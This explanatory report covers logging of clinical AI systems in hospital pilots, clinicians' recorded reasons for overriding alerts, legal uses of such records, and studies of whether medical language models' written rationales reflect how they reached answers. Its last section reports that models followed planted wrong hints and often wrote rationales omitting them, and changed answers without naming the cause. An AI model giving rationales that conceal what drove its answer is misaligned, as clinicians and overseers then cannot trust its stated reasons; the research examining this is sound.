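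The original model's design supports this interpretation but also suggests another. Its inputs included the time since each variable was last measured, so it could learn directly from testing habits. It also needed a current value for every variable at every five-minute step. When a result became too old to carry forward, the software moved it gradually towards the patient's own recent median. If the last lactate had been unusually high for that patient, the model would then receive a series of falling values, although nobody had taken a new sample. If BEACON still fills gaps this way, those falling values alone could lower the score. Removing the timing inputs would not fix this, because the software would still fill the gaps with the same values.

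Part of the fall might not be an error, because the team compared averages across records, and the patients with old results were not necessarily the same people as those with recent ones. A patient who has gone 20 hours without a test may also have steadier blood pressure, which would make a lower score reasonable even if it turned out to be wrong.

An engineer could separate these possibilities by rerunning the model on a stored set of inputs with only the time since the last lactate test changed, then restoring the time and changing only the filled-in lactate value. MedLog makes this experiment much easier because it records what the model received. Sorting the stored predictions by the age of the blood test can't replace the experiment, because other inputs may differ too.

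The developers had looked for this problem before deployment. In *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit*, Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2020) resampled their test data as though staff had taken measurements at regular intervals, and found only a minor effect. However, they had excluded moments when they could not determine the patient's state. Under the method described in the earlier version of their paper, if a patient's lactate was normal at 08:00 and high at the next test, at 20:00, they treated it as normal until 11:00 and as high from 17:00, and left the six hours in between unlabelled. They neither trained nor tested the model on those hours, although on the ward the system still has to return scores during them. They therefore left out part of the situation in which a patient gets worse while nobody is testing.

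The alarms may also influence testing. In the four hours after a new alarm, staff ordered a lactate test 74% of the time, compared with 60% in control periods from the same patients' stays. After adjustment for the time since the previous test, the hazard ratio was 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62), so at any moment in that window, a patient who had not yet had a test was 1.84 times as likely to get one if there had been an alarm.

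Doctors checking an alarm would produce this result. So would a drop in blood pressure that triggered the alarm, if the doctor responded to the patient without looking at the alarm. Comparing patients with themselves removes lasting differences between people, but a patient's condition still changes from hour to hour. A stronger comparison would use a ward where BEACON calculated alarms but did not display them. If staff there ordered just as many tests after a hidden alarm, the alarms could not be the reason.

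The answer affects how later scores should be interpreted. If alarms prompt tests, and a recent test itself tends to raise the score, one alarm could make the next more likely even if the patient's condition has not changed.

### Missed appointments and repeated answers

The New York pilot was much larger but involved a less dangerous decision. The Mount Sinai Health System uses a model from Epic, a maker of health-record software, to predict which patients will miss an appointment. Schedulers may then call those patients or double-book their slots. Between May and December 2025, the pilot produced 2,914,264 records for 791,319 patients. The model's AUROC was only 0.646.

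The model predicted too many missed appointments for most of the day but far too few in the evening. It put the average chance of an evening no-show at 31.7%, but patients missed 58.5% of these appointments. Women's health made up 42.2% of evening visits and 5.9% of visits at other times, so the team suggested that the model had fitted the daytime mix of patients but not the evening mix.

Mount Sinai could test that idea without changing the model by checking whether daytime women's health appointments had the same problem. If they did not, the mix of services would be a poor explanation. Evening clinics might also record attendance differently, in which case some of the error would be in the outcome data. The evening visits made up only 2,122 records, or 0.07% of the total, so an overall accuracy figure would have hidden the errors in them.

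Another finding required weather data, which MedLog has no field for. The team had to think of matching appointment dates with the US National Weather Service's archive. They found that during severe weather, no-shows rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points and the AUROC fell by up to 0.084.

In a San Diego pilot, a language model read patients' notes to help the hospital report on its sepsis care, a task that otherwise requires staff to complete a 63-step review of each chart. The pilot logged 3,766 calls to the model for 48 patients. The model answered each question seven times per run, and the system took the majority answer. On average, 95.4% of pairs of answers agreed. Agreement was 100% on whether a patient was pregnant but fell to 86.4% on whether there had been an infection, which the model had to infer from free text. When asked if a note showed that the patient had already left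 hospital, the model gave conflicting answers at least once for 36.6% of the patients.

Conflicting answers are a useful warning because at least one must be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake seven times. To measure accuracy, the hospital would need to compare the answers with a trustworthy reading of the notes.

### Explaining a pattern and explaining a case

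In Bern and New York, the logs revealed errors that recurred across many patients and gave the teams a reasonable idea of the cause. This kind of explanation may be the most valuable one for an engineer. But it explains a pattern and still has to be tested on the model. Even if the test confirms it, it may not apply to the next patient.

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients will be admitted to hospital, and it monitors the model's inputs with its own system. In mid-2023, that system detected a shift in the values of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. Staff could not tell from the values alone whether the patients or the measurements had changed. They investigated and found that the laboratories had switched to a new testing kit in March. To measure the effect on predictions, the team ran the model on the same patients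 with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the shift would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1% for about 1% of them.

Suppose that similar tests in Bern confirmed that old lactate results lower the score. A doctor sees a risk of 0.01 for a patient whose last test was 20 hours ago. She has good reason to be wary of the number and perhaps to order a new test, but she still doesn't know why this patient got 0.01. The old result may be responsible, or the patient may be young, with normal blood pressure, and would have got 0.01 even with a fresh result. The MedLog record contains the inputs and the score, but countless different models could produce that score from those inputs.

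The importance scores that BEACON stores do not fill this gap on their own, because they are post-hoc explanations that an engineer needs to test by rerunning the exact version of the model they explain. A language model like the one in San Diego would need many reruns, because its answer can change even when the inputs stay the same.

All this takes longer than a doctor has at 03:12. The log mainly serves the people who maintain and oversee the system, and doctors benefit later if those people act on what they find. In Bern, they might display the age of the last lactate result next to the risk score. That would have warned the doctor that the score was stale, but it would not have explained the score.

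### Storage, privacy and missing outcomes

MedLog's designers expect a hospital to generate gigabytes to terabytes of records a day, compared with kilobytes to gigabytes for syslog. They suggest keeping full details during a pilot or after an update, and then storing only a sample, or only events that seem risky. Either approach can discard the records that matter most. A random 1% sample of the New York data would have included about 21 evening appointments, probably too few to attract attention. In Bern, the dangerous scores were the low ones, so a log that kept only alarms would have missed them. MedLog's pilot in Vietnam has the same limit, because the system created a record only when the predicted probability of severe tetanus passed 50%.

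A hospital can also save space by storing pointers to the chart instead of copies, as Bern did. An engineer can then reconstruct what the model received only if the hospital has kept the original values. If someone corrects a mislabelled sample the next day and the database overwrites the old entry, the pointer now points to data the model never received.

The records contain sensitive information about patients and clinicians, including which clinicians ignored which alerts. The designers recommend the same protection as for medical records, including encryption and strict limits on access. Developers also worry that an attacker with enough pairs of inputs and outputs could copy a commercial model or work out whose data it was trained on.

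Pointers can also serve a legal purpose. The designers note that if AI outputs stay in the health record and MedLog only points to them, a US hospital can keep the log out of the "designated record set", the records that patients have a right to see. Elsewhere, though, they propose letting patients download their AI interactions along with the rest of their data. A family that wants to contest a decision may need the model version and the inputs, but under the first arrangement it may have no right to ask for them.

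Outcomes are the hardest field to fill in. Some take years to appear, and by then another hospital may be treating the patient. Even a prompt outcome can mislead. If an alarm in Bern leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, no circulatory failure follows and the alarm counts as false, a problem that Hyland and colleagues acknowledged. The opposite error is also possible, because the definition of circulatory failure requires a high lactate result, and a patient whom nobody tests cannot meet it. If alarms prompt tests, staff will record failures they would otherwise have missed, and the alarms will look more accurate than they are. It is not clear which error is larger.

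Feedback from clinicians may be sparse too. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a language-model assistant at a European university hospital. The hospital ran a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, then launched the assistant hospital-wide. Within five months 1,028 people had used it, but the volume of feedback was lower than during the pilot. Yuksel concludes that people report less once a tool becomes routine, and that hospitals need automated monitoring as well. A hospital's log also cannot include questions that doctors type into chatbots on their own phones.

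### Whether logging helps patients or clinicians

None of the four pilots compared patients' outcomes with and without logging. The Bern pilot was part of a randomised trial, but ETH Zurich's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON)*, the trial's registration, describes a comparison of usual care with and without BEACON. Parts of the intensive-care unit alternate between the two, and the researchers plan to include 1,962 patients and compare deaths and the severity of organ failure. The last patient's main results are due in May 2027, according to Syfrah (2025). If patients do better with BEACON, that will be evidence that the alerts help, but it will not show whether anyone needed to log them.

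The case that logging helps patients is therefore indirect. It is reasonable to expect that hospitals will fix the faults they find and that some fixes will help patients. The abstention rule in Bern is an example of a log leading to a change, but it is not yet evidence of better care. A direct test would have to give hospitals the same model and randomly assign only some of them to review its logs and act on them. Legal duties to keep logs will not show whether logging helps patients, since a hospital can comply without anyone reading the logs.

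The pilots did not measure clinicians' trust. MedLog's designers advise hospitals to present it as a tool for learning and to give clinicians a strong role in running it, because some may see it as a threat to their professional autonomy. Local figures from a log can support the guarantee of accuracy that mattered to most clinicians in the electrocardiogram interviews, but they may also undermine it. For example, a scheduler at Mount Sinai who learned how the model performed in the evening should trust it less after 17:00.

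## Reasons clinicians record when they follow or override an alert

Hospitals asked clinicians to justify their decisions on screen long before MedLog included a field for their feedback. Most of the evidence on these recorded reasons comes from prescribing. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, or that resembles one the patient is allergic to, the software interrupts with an alert. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, but overriding usually requires picking a reason from a menu. These alerts follow written rules, so the screen can show why each one appeared, whereas a clinician overriding a black-box model has no such reason to assess.

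### Reasons checked against the chart

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals. Over three years, prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts about drug interactions, although the hospitals had already trimmed the rules to reduce false alarms. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 338 of them (68%) appropriate, then checked whether those patients' charts supported the recorded reason.

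| Recorded reason | What the reviewers looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | The right test, ordered in time | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | A changed dose, or monitoring and any change it called for | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug for the claim to be credible | 63 of 78 (81%) |
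| Other, with nothing typed | A possible reason somewhere in the notes | 70 of 80 (88%) |

"Will monitor" was the most common reason and the one the charts supported least often. Some prescribers may have meant to order the test but forgotten. The sample came from the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the average prescriber may do better. The last row shows the opposite problem, where the notes often contained a reason missing from the form.

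*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. They considered the recorded reason as well as charts and guidelines, so a doctor could improve her own rating by picking a reason that sounded acceptable. All five studies that looked at harm reported more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides.

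Doctors can also make a sound decision without recording a useful reason for it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 4.2 million alerts, 95% of the total. They selected no reason for 38% of these overrides. For another 43%, the reason was "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. Doctors typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Yet two pharmacists who examined 307 of the overrides judged 79.5% of them appropriate. The sample was small and over-represented rare kinds of alert, but it suggests that a missing or meaningless reason is poor evidence of a bad decision.

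### Why menus produce default answers

Clinicians get into the habit of dismissing alerts because so few matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found that only 28 were clinically relevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in one year. Physicians there told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alarm and choose a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default.

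Three stock phrases made up 87% of the reasons recorded in Alabama, the most common being "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Prescribers gave incorrect allergy information as the reason for only 469 overrides, although in about half of all alerts the patient had received the same drug after staff recorded the allergy. A past dose doesn't prove that a patient tolerated the drug, but it is more useful for correcting the allergy list than the reasons most prescribers chose from the menu.

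Bad timing makes default answers more likely. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It appeared when a doctor opened the chart and blocked further work until the doctor accepted it, deferred it or gave a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts, mostly because they planned to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient. These plans are sensible, but a doctor would do the same at almost any visit. One doctor complained about the timing: "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

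Forcing a response had other drawbacks. Doctors could defer the alert without giving a reason, and they did so 14.6% of the time. Samal and colleagues suggest this may partly have been to avoid filling in the form. In four cases, a doctor seems to have ordered a drug by mistake. One patient discovered the error after noticing an unfamiliar medicine on the visit summary.

The typed comments were more useful to the designers than the menu. "Angioedema to ACE!" meant that the patient had reacted to the recommended type of drug with dangerous swelling, and "Not PCP" meant that the alert had reached the wrong doctor. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that the alert lowered blood pressure, but that result does not show whether asking for reasons contributed.

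Considered reasons take time to write, so a hospital that wants them will have to ask for them much less often than once per alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is just under five seconds each, enough to click on a menu but not to write a sentence. If every alert required a sentence that took 20 seconds, the total would be 295 hours. Postponing alerts may not save time either. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, postponing an alert took clinicians as long as completing it, partly because the alert came back.

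### Tetanus alerts in Ho Chi Minh City

MedLog's pilot in Vietnam collected clinicians' judgements under better conditions. Fifteen patients with tetanus at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City wore pulse sensors. An AI model used the shape of the pulse wave to estimate the probability that a patient had Ablett Grade 4 tetanus, the most severe form, in which the heart and circulation become unstable. When the probability passed 50%, the system alerted a study clinician who was not treating the patient, and the clinician then assessed the patient's condition. Clinicians annotated 1,105 of the pilot's 3,406 records.

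Clinicians' annotations identified causes of alerts that the model's outputs alone could not. In some patients with Grade 4 tetanus, clinicians linked alerts to unrecognised recovery or to a hospital-acquired infection, both of which change the pulse wave. *A global log for medical AI* gives a plausible reason for the model's trouble with recovering patients. More than 70% of the patients in the tetanus training data came from studies that covered only the first five days in hospital, so the model was trained on few recovering patients. Developers could add recordings from later in the illness.

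The system also logged whether clinicians responded to or ignored each alert, but these records were harder to interpret. Clinicians ignored more alerts for Grade 4 patients, even though they were more likely to judge those alerts correct. They may have been tired of alerts, unsure what to make of them, or already aware that the patient was very ill.

The analysis of annotations also covered only 06:00 to 16:00, when study clinicians were available. At night, 39.8% of alerts had a probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% during the day, so the researchers had the fewest human judgements for the hours when high-probability alerts were most common.

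They examined one patient closely during the transition to Grade 4:

| Alerts | Number | Heart rate (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the clinician as Grade 4 | 8 | 142 |
| Dismissed or doubted, but within six hours before the transition | 5 | 137 |
| False alarms, more than six hours from the transition | 20 | 126 |

In stable periods without alerts, the patient's heart rate was 112. The pulse wave also had a shallower dip after each beat during the five doubted alerts, as it did during the confirmed ones. The clinician may therefore have dismissed early signs of deterioration, and the researchers could discover this only because the log preserved both the doubts and the waveforms. The staff who recorded the transition did not know about the alerts, so the alerts could not have influenced its timing.

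Thirteen alerts from one patient are too few to establish how often clinicians wrongly doubt good alerts. Even if they had come from 13 different patients, the 95% confidence interval for the share doubted, five of 13, would run from about 14% to 68%. The true uncertainty is larger because a patient's pulse is similar from one hour to the next. The six-hour limit also affects the count, because a warning seven hours ahead is classed as a false alarm. The clinician may have been right at the time, because the patient had not yet reached Grade 4 and the developers had trained the model to recognise severe tetanus, not to predict it.

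Comparing the pulse waves does not explain the model's output either. The better alerts occurred with a fast heart rate, but the model may have responded to something else in the signal.

### Logs and reasons as legal evidence

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that US juries usually decide whether the care was reasonable after hearing experts hired by each side, whereas German courts rely heavily on independent experts they appoint.

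A log is most useful for establishing whether the doctor breached the duty of care. It can show what the system recommended and whether the doctor opened the alert before the patient deteriorated. A recorded reason adds the justification the doctor gave at the time. Neither can prove that different treatment would have prevented the injury, which requires medical evidence.

A recorded reason can also be used against the doctor who wrote it. The reviewers found no sign of the promised monitoring for 78 of the 121 "will monitor" overrides in the Harvard practices. If one of those patients had been injured, a lawyer could have argued that the doctor knew which precaution was necessary and failed to take it.

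It is less certain whether the patient's lawyer would see the log. Even if a hospital keeps its log out of the patient's official record, as MedLog's designers suggest, a US court can order the hospital to hand over other relevant records unless a legal privilege covers them. The clinician is also likely to be the one held responsible for the decision. According to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, courts have so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare AI.

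Too few cases involving medical AI have reached court to show how juries treat doctors who disagree with it, so researchers have used mock jurors. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, reports on an experiment led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a summary by the software company AZmed, gives the results for the 1,334 US adults who took part. When the AI had caught the bleed, 72.9% held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

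Telling jurors that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms reduced the figure for the bleed from 72.9% to 48.8%. A hospital could calculate this error rate from its own log if it had recorded the outcomes. The record of thousands of other scans might therefore help a radiologist in court more than the reason she gave for her decision on the disputed scan.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, later published in *Nature Health* (March 2026), Bernstein's team had 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had flagged. When he had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when he had read it once without the AI and again with it. The mistake and the brain damage were the same in both versions, so the difference came from how he had worked. The experiment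 cannot predict real verdicts, and according to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the bleed.

Tacconelli and colleagues asked a broader question, with a design that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had first used on 2,000 US adults. In their story, a woman with ovarian cancer comes to harm after her doctor accepts or rejects an AI system's advice on the dose of chemotherapy. People rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7:

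| Dose given | AI advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice, so her low rating could reflect either. It is fairer to compare doctors who gave the same dose. US adults rated either dose about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Among German physicians, this difference was clear only for the non-standard dose, and among German adults, only for the standard dose. The differences are modest and come from a survey about one invented case, but they give doctors some reason to agree with the AI.

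### Whether a recorded reason shows oversight

If a hospital wants to use recorded reasons as proof that clinicians oversee its AI, the reasons must show that clinicians judged each case themselves and were willing to reject the output. Most forms cannot show this, because they ask for a reason only when the clinician disagrees. In the Harvard practices and in the blood pressure trial, doctors who followed the alert did not have to explain why. A clinician who accepted a wrong output through automation bias would leave no reason. Asking clinicians to explain a small random sample of the outputs they accept would cover some of these cases without adding work to every decision.

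A clinician who expects a lawyer to read her reason also has a motive to make it sound careful. MedLog's designers list "liability management" among the system's benefits to hospitals. A self-protective reason may still be true, but the record can't show whether it is, because a doctor who examined the patient and one who did not can choose the same reason from a menu. None of the mock-juror experiments varied whether the doctor had recorded a reason, so it is not known whether recording one would protect her.

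Better evidence would come from comparing a sample of reasons with the charts, as Slight and colleagues did, or from having clinicians record a judgement before they see the output. A radiologist who records her first reading before seeing the AI's advice cannot be rationalising that advice, although she can still be careless. Even an honest record covers only the clinician's part. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates professional accountability from hospital governance and regulatory oversight, and a doctor's note does not show whether anyone validated the model or kept monitoring it.

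In the invented intensive-care case, the nurses' charts could confirm the blood pressure and urine output behind the doctor's override, and whether the hourly checks took place. Those charts would be good evidence that somebody was looking after the patient. But nobody reading the doctor's note would know to look at the repeat lactate orders, and the model will make the same mistake the next time a sample clots.

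## Written rationales from medical language models

The reasons a language model writes are harder to check than a doctor's "will monitor", which a hospital can compare with the chart. A model asked why it chose a diagnosis will nearly always produce a fluent answer that cites the patient's symptoms and test results, whether or not they determined the diagnosis. Researchers test whether they did by changing something and running the model again, as the engineer could in the invented intensive-care case.

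### How researchers test a stated reason

Researchers can delete a fact that the model cited and see whether its answer changes. They can also plant a hint, such as "the correct answer is B", and see whether the model follows it and whether the rationale mentions it. Another test is to edit the question, for example by making a mild symptom severe, and check whether the reasoning and the answer change. Researchers can also edit the reasoning, by deleting a step or cutting it short, and have the model continue from there.

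These methods began outside medicine. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes how Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features of a prompt could steer a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues later found that models also rationalised their answers after the fact on ordinary prompts with no planted cue, at rates that varied widely between models. *MamaReason* (2026) describes another early method, from Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who cut a model's reasoning short and asked for the answer immediately. If the answer is the same after a quarter of the reasoning, the rest probably did not determine it.

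Deleting cited facts produces a number called causal density, the average share of a model's stated reasons whose removal changes its answer. Suppose there are N questions. For question i, the model gives Tᵢ reasons, and removing them one at a time changes the answer cᵢ times. Then:

causal density = (c₁/T₁ + c₂/T₂ + … + c_N/T_N) / N

For example, a model gives four reasons for its first answer. Removing each one in turn changes the answer once, so the question scores 1/4. The model gives two reasons for its second answer, and one removal changes it, for a score of 1/2. It gives five reasons for its third answer, and no removal changes it, so the score is 0. The causal density is (0.25 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.25. This is higher than the share of all reasons that changed an answer (2 of 11, or 18%) because the measure weights each question equally, however many reasons the model gave.

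### Removing the facts a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) measured causal density in three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and had to support each one with a phrase copied from the question. The researchers then blacked out that phrase and asked the question again. Causal density was 0.10 for ChatGPT-5, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.12 for Claude, so about nine in ten removals left the answer unchanged.

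The researchers take this as a sign that the rationales were often unfaithful, but redundant clues could produce the same result. In an example from the paper, a six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles (bubbles) in his white blood cells. The model's reasoning includes all of these findings. The researchers delete the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections" but leave in the next sentence, which mentions that bacterial infections have put him in hospital several times. Deleting both mentions might still not change the model's answer, because the silver hair and the vacuoles point to the same rare immune disorder. A doctor who had honestly given all three reasons would also keep her diagnosis after losing one of them. Jiang and colleagues make the same objection, that removing one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from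 one that repeats information still in the question.

A fairer test would remove all the cited facts together, separately remove the same number of uncited facts, and compare how often the answer changed. If it changed equally often in both cases, the citations would not indicate which facts influenced the model's answer.

In Afolabi and colleagues' study, removing the cited facts did slightly more harm than good, as one would expect if some of them mattered. The paper reports that removals corrected wrong answers more often than they spoiled right ones, which would be odd if the models relied on those facts, but this is true only of the percentages. For ChatGPT-5, removals corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones. The model had started with only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, so it gained the equivalent of about 2.5 questions and lost about 4.6. The same calculation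 gives a net loss for the other two models.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with 150 exam questions and six models, five of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. For each answer, the model named five clinical concepts it had relied on, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. Only 23.3% of removals changed the answer.

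Redundant clues are a problem here too, and so is instability. As in the San Diego pilot, a model's answer can change from one run to the next, so an answer that changes after an edit might have changed anyway. The researchers had asked each unedited question ten times to measure this, but they do not report using those reruns as a control for the removals. Putting the two sets of figures side by side gives a rough idea of how much it matters:

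| Model | Removals that changed the answer | Reruns of the unedited question that departed from the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 9% |

Instability could account for nearly all the changes in OpenBioLLM, but only a small part of those in MedGemma and DeepSeek-R1. Subtracting the second column from the first leaves an average of about 13%, close to the figure from Afolabi and colleagues. The correction is crude because the two tests may have used different settings, but it suggests that 23.3% is too high an estimate of the share of cited concepts that made a difference on their own.

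The paper's worked example has the same weakness. It concerns a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, and GPT-4o-mini named "DiGeorge syndrome" as one of its concepts. The researchers count this concept among those that drove the answer. But DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own diagnosis and does not appear in the case as the paper presents it, so it is unclear what they removed. GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer when the researchers reworded the question but kept every clinical detail.

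Instability may also explain what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox: removing a concept changed the answer more often when the original answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). They suggest that models reach some right answers by a shortcut and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that models' answers are less stable on questions that are difficult for them, so almost any edit can change the answer.

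In the same study, two models agreed on the answer 81% of the time on average but shared only 9% of their cited concepts. This low overlap is weaker evidence of rationalisation than it seems, because a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 13% across repeated runs of the same question. Either the models pick their concepts almost at random or the measure treats different wordings of one concept as different concepts.

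### Editing the question or the reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. Some of their edits changed a clinically meaningful detail: they swapped the patient's age or sex, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or replaced "acute" with "chronic". The researchers then checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. For the 11 open-weight models, the results of 10,615 such edits were:

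| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The paper's main finding is that neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected 72.9% of the edits. In one case, the researchers changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, still discussed the acute form and recommended the same drug. A clinician who read that rationale closely would see that it answered a different question.

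Many of the other cases may be less damning. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, both considered the original answer still defensible or the edit too ambiguous to say otherwise, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable. Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful rationale should mention the new detail even when it makes no difference to the answer. This is debatable, because if a patient's age had no bearing on the choice of drug, an accurate account of what determined the choice would leave the age out.

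The answer changed after 19.5% of the edits, and in about 85% of those cases (16.6% of all edits), the reasoning did not mention the detail that the researchers had changed. These omissions are harder to excuse. Random variation probably did not cause the changes, because the models were set to always pick the most probable next word. The models may have been responding to the wording of the edits rather than their medical meaning, since answers changed about as often after edits that kept the clinical content intact. In either case, the rationale left out what changed the answer.

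The researchers first detected mentions of the edits by matching words, which could miss a paraphrase such as "a longer disease course" for "chronic". When they then had another language model judge whether the reasoning had used the edit, the share of unregistered edits rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 74.3%.

The researchers also damaged the models' written reasoning by deleting steps, altering numbers, changing the order or cutting the text in half. In 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Nine of the open-weight models generally did no better when they reasoned step by step than when they answered straight away. The models still received the full question with the damaged reasoning, so they could ignore that reasoning and solve the problem again.

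This is good evidence that the models did not need their written reasoning to answer these questions. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative" and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which must also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. A dermatologist who recognises a rash at a glance and then lists its features did not need the list to identify the rash, but the list may still accurately describe what she recognised.

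A better test would be to edit a case so that the correct answer changes. Jiang and colleagues describe a benchmark called MamaBench, which contains 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases. The cases in each pair differ in one detail that changes the correct diagnosis. A model that gives the same answer to both is wrong on at least one, and its reasoning would show whether it had taken that detail into account.

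### Planting a hint

Afolabi and colleagues also added a line to each of their 100 exam questions stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was right, accuracy rose to 99% or 100%. When it was wrong, the models usually followed it anyway:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
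| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

This is the strongest evidence of unfaithfulness in the three studies. The hint changed the answers, and two of the models then gave reasons for the wrong option without acknowledging the hint. Redundant clues cannot explain the change, because the hint pointed away from the answer that the rest of the question supported, and random variation from instability would not cut accuracy from 91% to 26%.

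The researchers probably undercounted mentions slightly, because they searched for set phrases and could have missed subtle acknowledgements. The models were also limited to explanations of two to four sentences. Some researchers dispute how much an unmentioned hint proves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists a paper whose title includes the claim that reasoning "can be faithful without hint verbalization". A rationale can omit one influence and describe the others correctly, but in this experiment it omitted the influence that mattered most, and a clinician who had not seen the hint would have had no reason to suspect it.

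Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint, so mentioning it did not improve the answers. Disclosing the hint would still help a reader, who could see that the answer relied on someone's assertion and give the answer less weight.

The closest thing to a hint in a hospital might be a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis, or an earlier doctor's note that later tests have contradicted. These cues are subtler than a statement that "the correct answer is B", and models may respond to them differently. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) suggests in its title that how a cue reaches a model matters. Afolabi and colleagues found this too. They showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always option B, a kind of cue that had misled older models, but the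 models wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of the test questions.

### How far the results apply to newer models

The percentages from these three studies shouldn't be applied to a product that a hospital buys in late 2026. The commercial models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. Many of the other models are small. Most of the open-weight models in Xu and colleagues' study have between seven and nine billion weights, and one, Meditron-7B, answered only 24% of the questions correctly. That study also has no figure for unregistered edits in its three commercial models, because the researchers didn't save the models' reasoning.

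Newer models might do better or worse. In the study by Xu and colleagues, training a model to reason at length did not reliably help. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained this way, left 50.9% of edits unregistered, a smaller share than most models. However, its answer changed without any mention of the edited detail after 35.8% of edits, more than twice the average. HuatuoGPT-o1, trained for medical reasoning, left 79.5% of edits unregistered.

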